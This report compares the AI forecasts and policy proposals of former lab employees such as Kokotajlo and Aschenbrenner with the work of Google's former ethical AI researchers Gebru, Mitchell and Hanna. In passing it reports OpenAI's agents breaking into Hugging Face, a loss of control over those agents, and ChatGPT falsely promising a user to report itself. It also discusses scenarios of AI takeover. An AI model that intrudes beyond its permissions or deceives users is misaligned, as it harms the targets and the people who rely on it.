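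The forecasters' model assumes that getting from automated research to AGI takes only more AI research, which Tadepalli disputes. The forecasters had considered delays, and in August Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the model, adjusted his own forecast to allow a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make this stage last at least six months. That is still a small concession to someone who thinks the bottleneck could last for years.

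Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects full automation around 2040. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that the gap mattered less than it seemed, since society needs a sensible plan at either probability.

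### Scores on 17 predictions

Each prediction in the table named an event or a figure, was due by the end of 2026, and had already been publicly graded by its author or someone else. Graders prefer to discuss striking hits and misses, so the sample is not representative and the share of hits is not an accuracy rate. "Early" means the event came before the predicted date. "Late" means it came after that date, or that events were moving in the predicted direction but had not reached the predicted point by then.

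The verdicts on the 2021 scenario follow the outside grading and Collier's (2026) interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, in which he and Kokotajlo went through Kokotajlo's predictions. The verdicts on "AI 2027" come from its authors, mainly in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Work | Prediction | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
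| What 2026 Looks Like | AI revenue can repay training costs within a year or so | 2023 | OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion | Right |
| What 2026 Looks Like | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The US imposed controls in 2022 | Early |
| What 2026 Looks Like | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 operations | 2024 | Grok-2 used roughly 3 × 10^25 | Right |
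| What 2026 Looks Like | New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Factories opened late and the shortage grew worse | Wrong |
| What 2026 Looks Like | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | 2024 | Chatbots kept spreading quickly | Wrong |
| What 2026 Looks Like | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI | Early |
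| What 2026 Looks Like | AI assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | Coding agents became widely used | Right |
| What 2026 Looks Like | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | 2026 | ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 | Early |
| What 2026 Looks Like | AI censorship and propaganda split the internet into separate territories | 2026 | Some partisan platforms appeared, but no such split | Wrong |
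| Situational Awareness | AI revenue reaches a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | The most generous estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion | Late |
| AI 2027 | AI agents sold as personal assistants struggle to win users | Mid-2025 | ChatGPT agent fitted the description | Right |
| AI 2027 | The best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Mid-2025 | 74.5%, rising to 81% by the end of the year | Late |
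| AI 2027 | The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 | Late |
| AI 2027 | The leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion | Right |
| AI 2027 | The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | The lead was two months at most | Wrong |
| AI 2027 | China merges its AI companies' research into a national effort | Mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of it by August | Wrong |
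| AI 2027 | AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | The authors put reality five months ahead, based on METR's estimate for Anthropic | Early |

The last score is the least reliable because METR estimated the pace of all AI progress at one company, which is slightly different from the quantity in the scenario. The range of METR's estimate also included a much smaller effect.

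Most of the wrong predictions concern what governments, factories and the public would do. The outside grader saw the same pattern in the full list for 2022 to 2024, where technical claims were more accurate than social ones, and also found that Kokotajlo had slightly underestimated what AI would be able to do. The pattern matters for reading "AI 2027", because its endings depend heavily on how a president, a company's managers and the Chinese government behave.

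Kokotajlo was fairly hard on himself in Collier's interview, but less so about his propaganda prediction. He said he was probably wrong, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That may be true, but he had predicted an effect obvious enough to divide the internet, so the prediction still fails if nobody can find one.

The deadlines for most of Aschenbrenner's dated predictions have not yet passed. He expected AGI by 2027, a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence around the end of the decade. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) counted one clear miss, his undated claim that it would become much harder for open models to compete as labs stopped publishing their methods, but Chinese developers have released open models only months behind the American leaders. Another evaluation, done largely by Claude, instead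 rated his revenue forecast the clearest miss.

### Grading the pace of "AI 2027"

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. At that rate, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and finish by mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power slowed as they expected.

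Counting every prediction equally gave an average score of 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown roughly on schedule. The forecasters grouped the predictions by subject so that those seven would not dominate, and reported the lower score that resulted, which is a good sign in people grading themselves.

Other choices were also debatable. Coding time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph the authors had originally shared. A reader who had relied on the graph could reasonably use the second number. Many of the qualitative predictions the authors marked as on track were easy. For example, one passage described companies training models to follow a written specification, which the authors admitted was already true when they published.

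By August 2026 their estimate of the pace had risen to 70–90%. The November figure that put events ahead of schedule is based on one indicator, the speed-up from AI, and doesn't replace the wider comparison.

Forecasts that expected progress somewhat too soon were still more accurate than most others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

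### What working at a lab contributed

The effect of inside knowledge is unusually easy to study in Kokotajlo's case, because he forecast AGI before, during and after his time at OpenAI. His median was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2029 by August 2021. He joined OpenAI in 2022, and his median was 2027 by that December. Roughly four decades of the shift therefore came before he joined, and he wrote that even the later two-year change came mostly from public information. His most thoroughly graded work, the 2021 scenario, contains no inside knowledge.

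The promised continuation of Kokotajlo's 2021 story never appeared, and his job at OpenAI may be why. Alexander (2025) explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that the company limited how much Kokotajlo could speculate in public while he worked there.

"AI 2027" lists "experience at OpenAI" as one of five inputs, along with trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes. Kokotajlo was the only one of its five authors who had worked at a frontier lab. His experience probably helped most with the parts of the story about how a lab behaves, such as how managers respond when a safety team objects and a competitor is close behind. It would have helped less with the dates, which came from METR's public measurements and the authors' judgement.

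Aschenbrenner wrote that his essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". San Francisco gossip is a kind of inside knowledge, and people who have worked at a lab hear more of it, but readers can't tell which of his claims rest on it.

Current employees may now matter more to these forecasts than former ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines in April 2026 partly because lab researchers they respected kept saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research was coming soon. They gave this only a little weight, since many other researchers disagreed. In August they used surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of how much faster AI made them at coding had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Staff may well overestimate their own company's product, but that bias would explain the rise only if it had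 also grown very quickly.

The report by METR, an outside evaluator, then moved the dates further than any of this. It drew on measurements of what was happening inside a lab rather than former employees' memories. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) described many people revising their timelines in response to the report, among them Paul Christiano of OpenAI's nonprofit board, who now saw a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months. He also found many sceptics.

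### Readers in government and finance

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read "AI 2027" and worried about the subject. This is the clearest evidence that a senior official read any of these works. There is no public evidence that "AI 2027" changed a decision. Seven months after the interview, President Trump issued his order against state AI laws, which does not appear to follow Kokotajlo's advice.

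The scenario led to invitations for Kokotajlo to testify. He appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, according to AI Futures Project, and before New York City Council the following week. By then he and his colleagues had published a second scenario, "AI 2040", centred on a plan to slow AI development.

"Situational Awareness" reached people close to power sooner. Ivanka Trump recommended it on X in September 2024. That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. People often cite the proposal as a sign of the essay's influence because it closely resembles the government project that Aschenbrenner had predicted, but the commissioners may have got the idea elsewhere, since the comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common.

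The essay's influence on investors is easier to document, because Aschenbrenner became an investor himself. When the essay came out, he announced an investment firm based on its argument. His early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

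Aschenbrenner's fund suggests he meant what he wrote, since he staked his career and other people's money on it. Its returns are weaker evidence that he was right, because shares in chipmakers and power companies can rise when investors expect AGI, whether or not it arrives, and his essay gave them reasons to expect it. He also now has a financial interest in people continuing to expect AGI, which he did not have as a researcher at OpenAI, or at least not on this scale.

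## Google's former ethical AI researchers

Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Alex Hanna argue that companies exaggerate what AI can do and that the harms most worth regulating have already begun. They reject the premise, shared by Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, that AGI is coming soon and the main question is how to survive it. Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, where Hanna was a sociologist. Gebru left in December 2020 (she says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation). Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, and Hanna resigned a year later.

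The Google group's main evidence is published research that draws on public sources, so readers can check it. William Saunders and Rosie Campbell, by contrast, asked people to trust their accounts of what they had seen inside OpenAI.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They submitted the paper to a computing conference in October 2020, and Gebru lost her job nine days before the conference accepted it, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. One of the four listed authors, "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", is Mitchell, whose employer had wanted its staff's names off the paper. Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits seven contributors to the paper, so three Google researchers worked on it without being listed as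 authors.

The paper, a review with no new experiments, argues from existing results that researchers should stop relying on ever larger models and ever more data, and should weigh the costs before building anything.

### Energy and money

The paper cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that developing a single model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues at Google, who could look up what the search had used, calculated that the true figure was about three tonnes, 88 times lower. But they also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, more than the original estimate of 284.

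Bender and colleagues were right that running models might eventually use more energy than training them. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used only 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. But people send billions of prompts, and the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to more than double between 2024 and 2030, mainly because of AI.

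"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to bear the climate harm from English language models when nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi, their language. This argument looks weaker now because Google Translate added Dhivehi in May 2022, using a large model trained on many languages at once. Scale therefore helped with the neglect the paper had described, although the Maldives still bears the climate harm.

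Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, reports Gebru's view that AI data centres aren't really necessary, which goes further than her earlier criticism. Small models are enough for some jobs, but nobody has shown that they can do everything people now use large ones for.

### Training data that nobody had examined

Bender and colleagues argued that even a huge collection of web text for training models can be narrow. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Google filtered its C4 dataset to exclude any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, which Bender and colleagues predicted would also remove pages written by and for gay and transgender people.

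Jesse Dodge and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested this claim later in 2021 and directly confirmed it. They found that pages mentioning sexual orientation were among the most likely to be removed. The filter also removed 42% of the documents that their software classed as African American English, compared with about 6% of those it classed as white-aligned English.

The same study weakened another claim in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", that such datasets are too large to document after the fact, because Dodge and colleagues had documented one. But late documentation may reveal harmful content only after a dataset has been used. In December 2023 Stanford researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public image dataset that developers had already used to train models. Secrecy has since become a bigger obstacle to documentation than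 size. OpenAI published almost nothing about GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't examine it. "Stochastic Parrots" recommended collecting only as much data as a team could document, but no frontier lab appears to have adopted this practice.

Bender and colleagues also thought that even large corporations probably couldn't afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with changing social views. Companies now release new models every few months, and chatbots can search the web.

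### Bias

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that language models would absorb prejudice from their training data and repeat it. The best later evidence shows a subtler prejudice than most of the paper's examples. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models statements in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder cases, sentenced them to death more often. Training on human feedback had taught the models to avoid openly racist statements but had not removed this hidden prejudice. The study covered models up to GPT-4, so it can't show how newer ones behave.

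That feedback training also complicates the paper's account of whose views models express. Bender and colleagues warned that white supremacist and misogynistic views were overrepresented in the training data. But in 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with opinion polls and found that models trained on feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. These groups are not marginalised, so the paper's concern about dominant groups still applies, but developers' later choices matter as much as the raw text.

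### Fluent text and understanding

The title comes from the paper's most famous argument, which combines a claim about people with one about machines. The first is that people can't help reading meaning and intention into fluent text, even when nobody is accountable for it. The paper reproduces a fluent, detailed GPT-3 answer that gives the leader of the Wagner mercenary group a seat in the Russian parliament, which he does not appear to have held. Since then a Google engineer has declared a chatbot sentient, which DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* lists among the harms that came true. Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT are a better example, because he believed both its mathematics and its promise to report itself. Even a hostile critique, *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), conceded that users who don't know a model's limits easily mistake coherence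 for truth.

Bender and colleagues also claimed that a language model learns only the form of language and has no access to meaning, and this claim has held up much worse. They described a model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences it has seen, without "any model of the world". Bender and Alexander Koller had made the theoretical case in 2020, arguing that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and that no model trained purely on text would be able to. GPT-3 was trained purely on text, and it could already add two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

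In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a world model from strings of symbols alone. They trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had an internal representation of which player held each square. When they altered that representation, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Although a board game is a very simple world, the model had learned to represent it without ever seeing a board.

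Haphazard stitching can't explain how AI systems now finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, or how they prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, with computers checking each step. Current systems also learn from images and from graded attempts at problems, so they are no longer pure language models in the paper's sense, as a defender of the paper can point out. But developers still start from a large text predictor, the approach the authors feared would lead researchers "down the garden path".

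One can also define understanding as requiring an intention to communicate. No test result could then refute the claim that models don't understand, but we also couldn't use the claim to predict what they will be able to do. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called today's AI "faulty, unreliable systems" and warnings of extinction overblown. AI can be both unreliable and very capable, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. Her doubts about extinction now need an argument that doesn't depend on models being parrots.

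### Research without technology companies' money

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after leaving Google, with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. Hanna joined as director of research. One of DAIR's first projects used satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes South African neighbourhoods.

DAIR's independence is meant to solve the problem Gebru faced at Google, where her employer could object to a paper before publication. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy", complained that researchers test models on the data used to train them, and said funding had to come from outside corporations and the military. She named Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that builds language-revival tools on a small budget, as an example to follow.

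The foundations that fund DAIR have their own agendas, but they don't sell AI products. Miles Brundage's auditing institute launched with about twice as much funding as DAIR, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. DAIR has fewer conflicts of interest but less access. It can study systems that people already use and the workers who label data for them, but not unreleased models.

### The 2023 statement against the pause letter

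In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots". The paper's four listed authors objected within days, complaining that the letter's good proposals, such as watermarking AI-generated media, were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

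They named three dangers they considered more pressing: worker exploitation and data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They wanted regulators to require transparency and hold companies accountable.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing someone only meant that they endorsed the sentence in question. The footnote was a poor choice even by that standard, because the sentence warned of AI with "human-competitive intelligence" while the cited paper argued that language models understood nothing.

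Mitchell made a more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could tell which systems counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This was a serious flaw in a proposal that depended on the threshold. The statement has aged less well, because it treated human-competitive intelligence as imaginary. The statement also called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with talk of apocalypse. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about present harms. Such talk could still distract legislators, because their time is more limited than survey respondents' concern.

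### The "TESCREAL" dispute

In April 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper about the people who want AGI. They use the acronym "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four movements hope, in different ways, that technology will take people far beyond their present limits. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

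Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the push for AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build it. They say members of this movement use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.

This claim has some historical basis. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. The movements also share members, such as Nick Bostrom, who co-founded a transhumanist association and later helped to develop longtermism. But a movement's origins are weak evidence of what its members believe now, and Gebru and Torres would need surveys or a close study of company decisions to show that these ideas shape products.

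Critics object to the TESCREAL grouping itself. *Against TESCREALISM* argues that anyone can discredit an idea by placing it in an arbitrary set with worse ones. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It doesn't predict much about people's views on AGI, since the bundle includes people racing to build it and people who want to ban it. Profit would also explain the race without any philosophy. The strongest part of the original TESCREAL paper is its recommendation to build systems for defined tasks. That recommendation doesn't depend on the paper's history, because testers can check a translation system far more thoroughly than a machine meant to do everything.

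### Mitchell on agents and general intelligence

Mitchell made a similar case in 2025 without the genealogy. By then she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, she and three colleagues ranked systems by how much control people hand over:

- a simple processor, whose output has no effect on what the program does next
- a router, which chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out
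- a tool caller, which decides how to run a function
- a multi-step agent, which decides when to continue and when to stop
- a fully autonomous agent, which writes and runs new code

They argued that risks to people grow at each level, and that developers should stop before the last one. To show the value of human control, they cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people checked before responding.

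In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face itself. The break-in illustrates Mitchell's warning very well, but one incident doesn't establish that risk rises steadily with autonomy. Read strictly, her proposed limit would also rule out coding agents that many programmers now depend on, because these agents routinely write and run new code, often inside a restricted environment. The paper would be more useful if it specified which restrictions make such an agent acceptable.

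Mitchell also joined 15 co-authors on *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argued that researchers can't measure progress towards a goal with no agreed definition, and that pursuing it crowds out better-specified work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, supports their argument, since it had a precise goal and won its makers a Nobel Prize. Recent advances in mathematics and programming are evidence against it, because they came mostly from companies trying to build general systems.

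### Hanna's book with Bender

Hanna published *The AI Con* in May 2025 with Emily Bender, the linguist who was first author on "Stochastic Parrots". They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for several unrelated technologies, and that employers use the hype to replace workers with something cheaper and worse. They advise readers to ask what a system does, who benefits and how it was tested, and to ridicule inflated claims.

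In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its helpline soon after the staff voted to unionise, and promoted a chatbot called Tessa. It took Tessa offline within weeks because the chatbot was giving users dieting advice.

Hanna and Bender's questions are worth asking of any product, but their general dismissal of the technology was already doubtful in 2025 and is much harder to defend now. A reader who followed the book's advice would have spotted the problems with Tessa but might have overlooked how useful coding agents would be.

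### Workers' right to speak

Shortly before she left Google, Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on something like whistleblower protection for ethical AI researchers. This was three and a half years before the "Right to Warn" letter.

After her exit, 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 outside supporters signed a petition demanding that Google explain how it had handled the paper and commit to research integrity. The employees were about 2% of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but they signed by name while still working there, which four of the "Right to Warn" signatories felt unable to do. Nine members of Congress also wrote to Google asking for an explanation. In March 2021 the employee group behind the petition asked lawmakers for stronger whistleblower protection and asked conferences to refuse papers that corporate lawyers had edited.

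California's SB 53 would have done little to protect Gebru, because she wanted to publish a paper about biased data and energy use, not report a catastrophic danger to officials.

Gebru and Hanna have also advocated for data labelers and content moderators, whom the later campaigns rarely mention. DAIR supports the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which these workers investigate their own workplaces. Most are contractors, whom SB 53 does not cover.

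### Who was heard

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and within days was widely quoted as a critic of AI. A week later, 16 women and nonbinary experts, including Gebru, published a letter arguing that journalists relied too heavily on wealthy white men. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) summarised their complaint that the attention to Hinton's warnings was the latest case of people ignoring alarms from anyone who is not "a masculine tech executive". The letter, as published by Free Press, also criticised former executives who become "fly-by-night activists" after profiting from what they built. When she resigned, Hanna had made the related argument that Google's ordinary way of working entrenched racial inequality.

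Some evidence supports them. Hinton ranked critics by the kind of harm they described when he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. SB 53 makes the same distinction in law. Google never reversed its position on Gebru's exit, whereas OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week.

The Google researchers did receive considerable attention. *Stochastic Parrots*, a page on Bender's university website, lists press coverage from the first days of the dispute. The Senate invited Mitchell to the same hearing as Saunders. Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award in September 2026 for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). Officials also respond to present harms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, for example,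 pressed OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children. Women such as Helen Toner and Mira Murati were among the most influential witnesses against OpenAI's leadership.

Timing and fame could explain much of the difference. Gebru left two years before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI, and Hinton had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Leaked documents that contradicted OpenAI's chief executive also gave the company a specific reason to retreat quickly. A fair test would compare people of similar rank who left at about the same time with different complaints. Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, who resigned in the same week, come close to meeting those conditions. Sharma warned of a world in peril, Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT, and the press covered both. One pair can't rule out bias, and nobody appears to have published a larger comparison.

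The Google researchers may have influenced the labs' daily practice more than they influenced news coverage. In 2019, while still at Google, Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that report how a model performs and for whom. The system cards that Steven Adler criticised OpenAI for leaving out developed from model cards.

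## Where former employees' policy proposals conflict

Most former employees who criticise the labs want outsiders to supervise them, but they disagree about who should do it and what the supervisor should try to prevent. Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI at the same time and came to expect AI to take over AI research at about the same date, but they propose nearly opposite policies. Kokotajlo wants the US and China to open their AI research to each other's inspectors, while Aschenbrenner wants the US government to keep its country's AI research secret from China.

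The table compares the latest detailed policy statement from each of eight people. Aschenbrenner's dates from 2024. He sent investors a 167-page letter in November 2026, but *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a forecast of faster progress that markets have underpriced.

| Person | Main danger | Policy | Who would carry it out | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Humans lose control of superintelligence | Delay it to about 2040 and do all AI training in the open | The US and Chinese governments, with inspectors from other countries | Each side can verify that the other is complying |
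| Aschenbrenner | China steals superintelligence or builds it first | Combine the leading labs in a secure national project | The US government, with companies as contractors | Superintelligence will decide military power, and a government can control it |
| Miles Brundage | Labs make safety claims that nobody can check | Independent audits and verified international agreements | Professional auditors, and governments for the agreements | Outsiders can judge a lab if they get deep access |
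| Jacob Coxon | Humans lose control of self-improving AI | A slowdown among the developers | The labs together, but not by their own decision alone | Each lab carries on because it expects a competitor to |
| Alex Turner | Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as well as an AI takeover | Binding limits in contracts, and eventually in law | Independent auditors, review bodies and legislators | Ethical insiders do not reliably stand firm |
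| Zoë Hitzig | Advertising exploits what users confide to chatbots | Other ways to pay for free access, or binding control over user data | Independent overseers or a data trust | Advertising revenue will wear down a company's promises |
| Timnit Gebru | Harm from systems already in use, and concentrated corporate power | Systems built for defined tasks, with transparency and accountability | Regulators and independently funded researchers | Nobody can make a machine meant to do everything safe |
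| Margaret Mitchell | People hand over too much control to AI agents | No fully autonomous agents | Developers | Risk to people rises with autonomy |

### Whether to race or slow down

Aschenbrenner described his government project in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He called this mainly a prediction but also wrote that it was the only sane option, so it's fair to judge it as a proposal.

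Aschenbrenner's best argument for a government project is that if China can steal an American model, American safety precautions stop mattering, because the Chinese government can run the same model with whatever precautions it likes. He doubts that any private company can withstand a determined Chinese espionage effort. He argues that a government project could protect the models and build a clear lead over China, and that the US could then "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems.

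Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, says the plan depends on rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes, and AI that remains controllable. Kokotajlo accepts the first two but not the third, at least if AI systems build their own successors at full speed. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he said that humans would most likely lose control at some point, and that a country that loses control of its superintelligence hasn't won anything.

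Kokotajlo sorts the options into five plans. Among them, Plan D is to race as fast as possible, Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China, and Plan S is to shut everything down. Plan B adds measures to Plan C to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage or even missile strikes. Aschenbrenner's project would fall somewhere between C and B. Both plans are constrained by the American lead, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months, because the United States can't slow down by more than its lead and stay ahead.

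His own recommendation is Plan A, which he and his co-authors set out in "AI 2040" in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". It would work roughly like this:

1. The countries that make AI chips agree to send all new ones to registered data centres.
2. Inspectors from the US, China and third countries such as Singapore monitor each site.
3. Data centres that train models publish everything they do. Those that only serve customers stay private, but slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training.
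4. Both governments hold kill switches for the new data centres.

The plan includes kill switches because computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, perhaps a hundredfold, which would make any new race faster if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast, so after a hundredfold increase the new race would run about ten times as fast as the old one. For anyone who thinks a country could tamper with the switches, he suggests that the US build its data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

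Aschenbrenner's essay contains an objection to Plan A, which is that publishing all training research would give China the secrets he wants to protect. Kokotajlo sees that as an advantage because he wants companies in several countries to catch up. If all the leading labs are American, he argues, a president could nationalise them and control every advanced AI at once. Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to prevent abuse. He points out that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have checked the government for centuries, whereas special governance arrangements at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". Kokotajlo asks how the Supreme Court could check a president's use of AI systems when it can't see how they were trained or what they are doing.

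Kokotajlo has the better argument about control, and OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July 2026 supports it. But a verified deal requires China to agree, and any American programme that treats China as the enemy makes this less likely. Governments also need to know that inspections would work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which Brundage co-wrote with Harack, Trager, Reuel and others, argues that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. In August, Kokotajlo gave Plan A only an 18% chance of happening, and he thinks there would still be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it did. Aschenbrenner conceded that he was "not confident that a government project would be competent".

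Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research and now sits on its nonprofit board, combines parts of both positions. He wants labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Patel (2026) explains in *Paul Christiano* that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and American labs could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. Aschenbrenner's fear of theft can therefore also be a reason to slow down.

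Both Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo have changed their minds. Aschenbrenner opposed heavy government involvement in AGI, as he did in most industries, until he joined a lab and concluded that start-ups were not equipped to handle superintelligence. Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in "AI 2040" until the US and China make a deal. He thinks serious domestic regulation should come first and would make a deal more likely. He also said Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, may be right that constant talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful idea. Patel reports that by late November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agreed that the US should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

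### Whether extinction or present harm comes first

Kokotajlo ranks the dangers of superintelligence in this order: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses and terrorists with biological weapons. His list does not include biased systems, stolen data and exploited workers, which Gebru has spent years studying.

The argument for putting extinction first is that nobody could correct the mistake of losing control of a superintelligence, whereas courts can compensate people for discrimination and companies can withdraw a harmful chatbot. This argument doesn't depend on the probability being high. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning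 superintelligence.

Gebru answers that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, and recent state legislation is an example. *Testimony* (2026), submitted to a New York State Senate hearing in January, objected that this legislation applied only to systems costing over $100 million in computing, and only to disasters with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A small company's system that wrongly denies people jobs would fall outside both limits, however many people it affected.

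Hitzig's proposals concern a harm that is just beginning. In a *New York Times* essay in February 2026, she said she was leaving OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She objected that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising gives a company a reason to use this information to manipulate them. She did not call advertising unethical, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run. She offered three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace expensive labour could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else. A company could accept advertising but give independent overseers binding power over its use of personal data. Or users could place their data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them.

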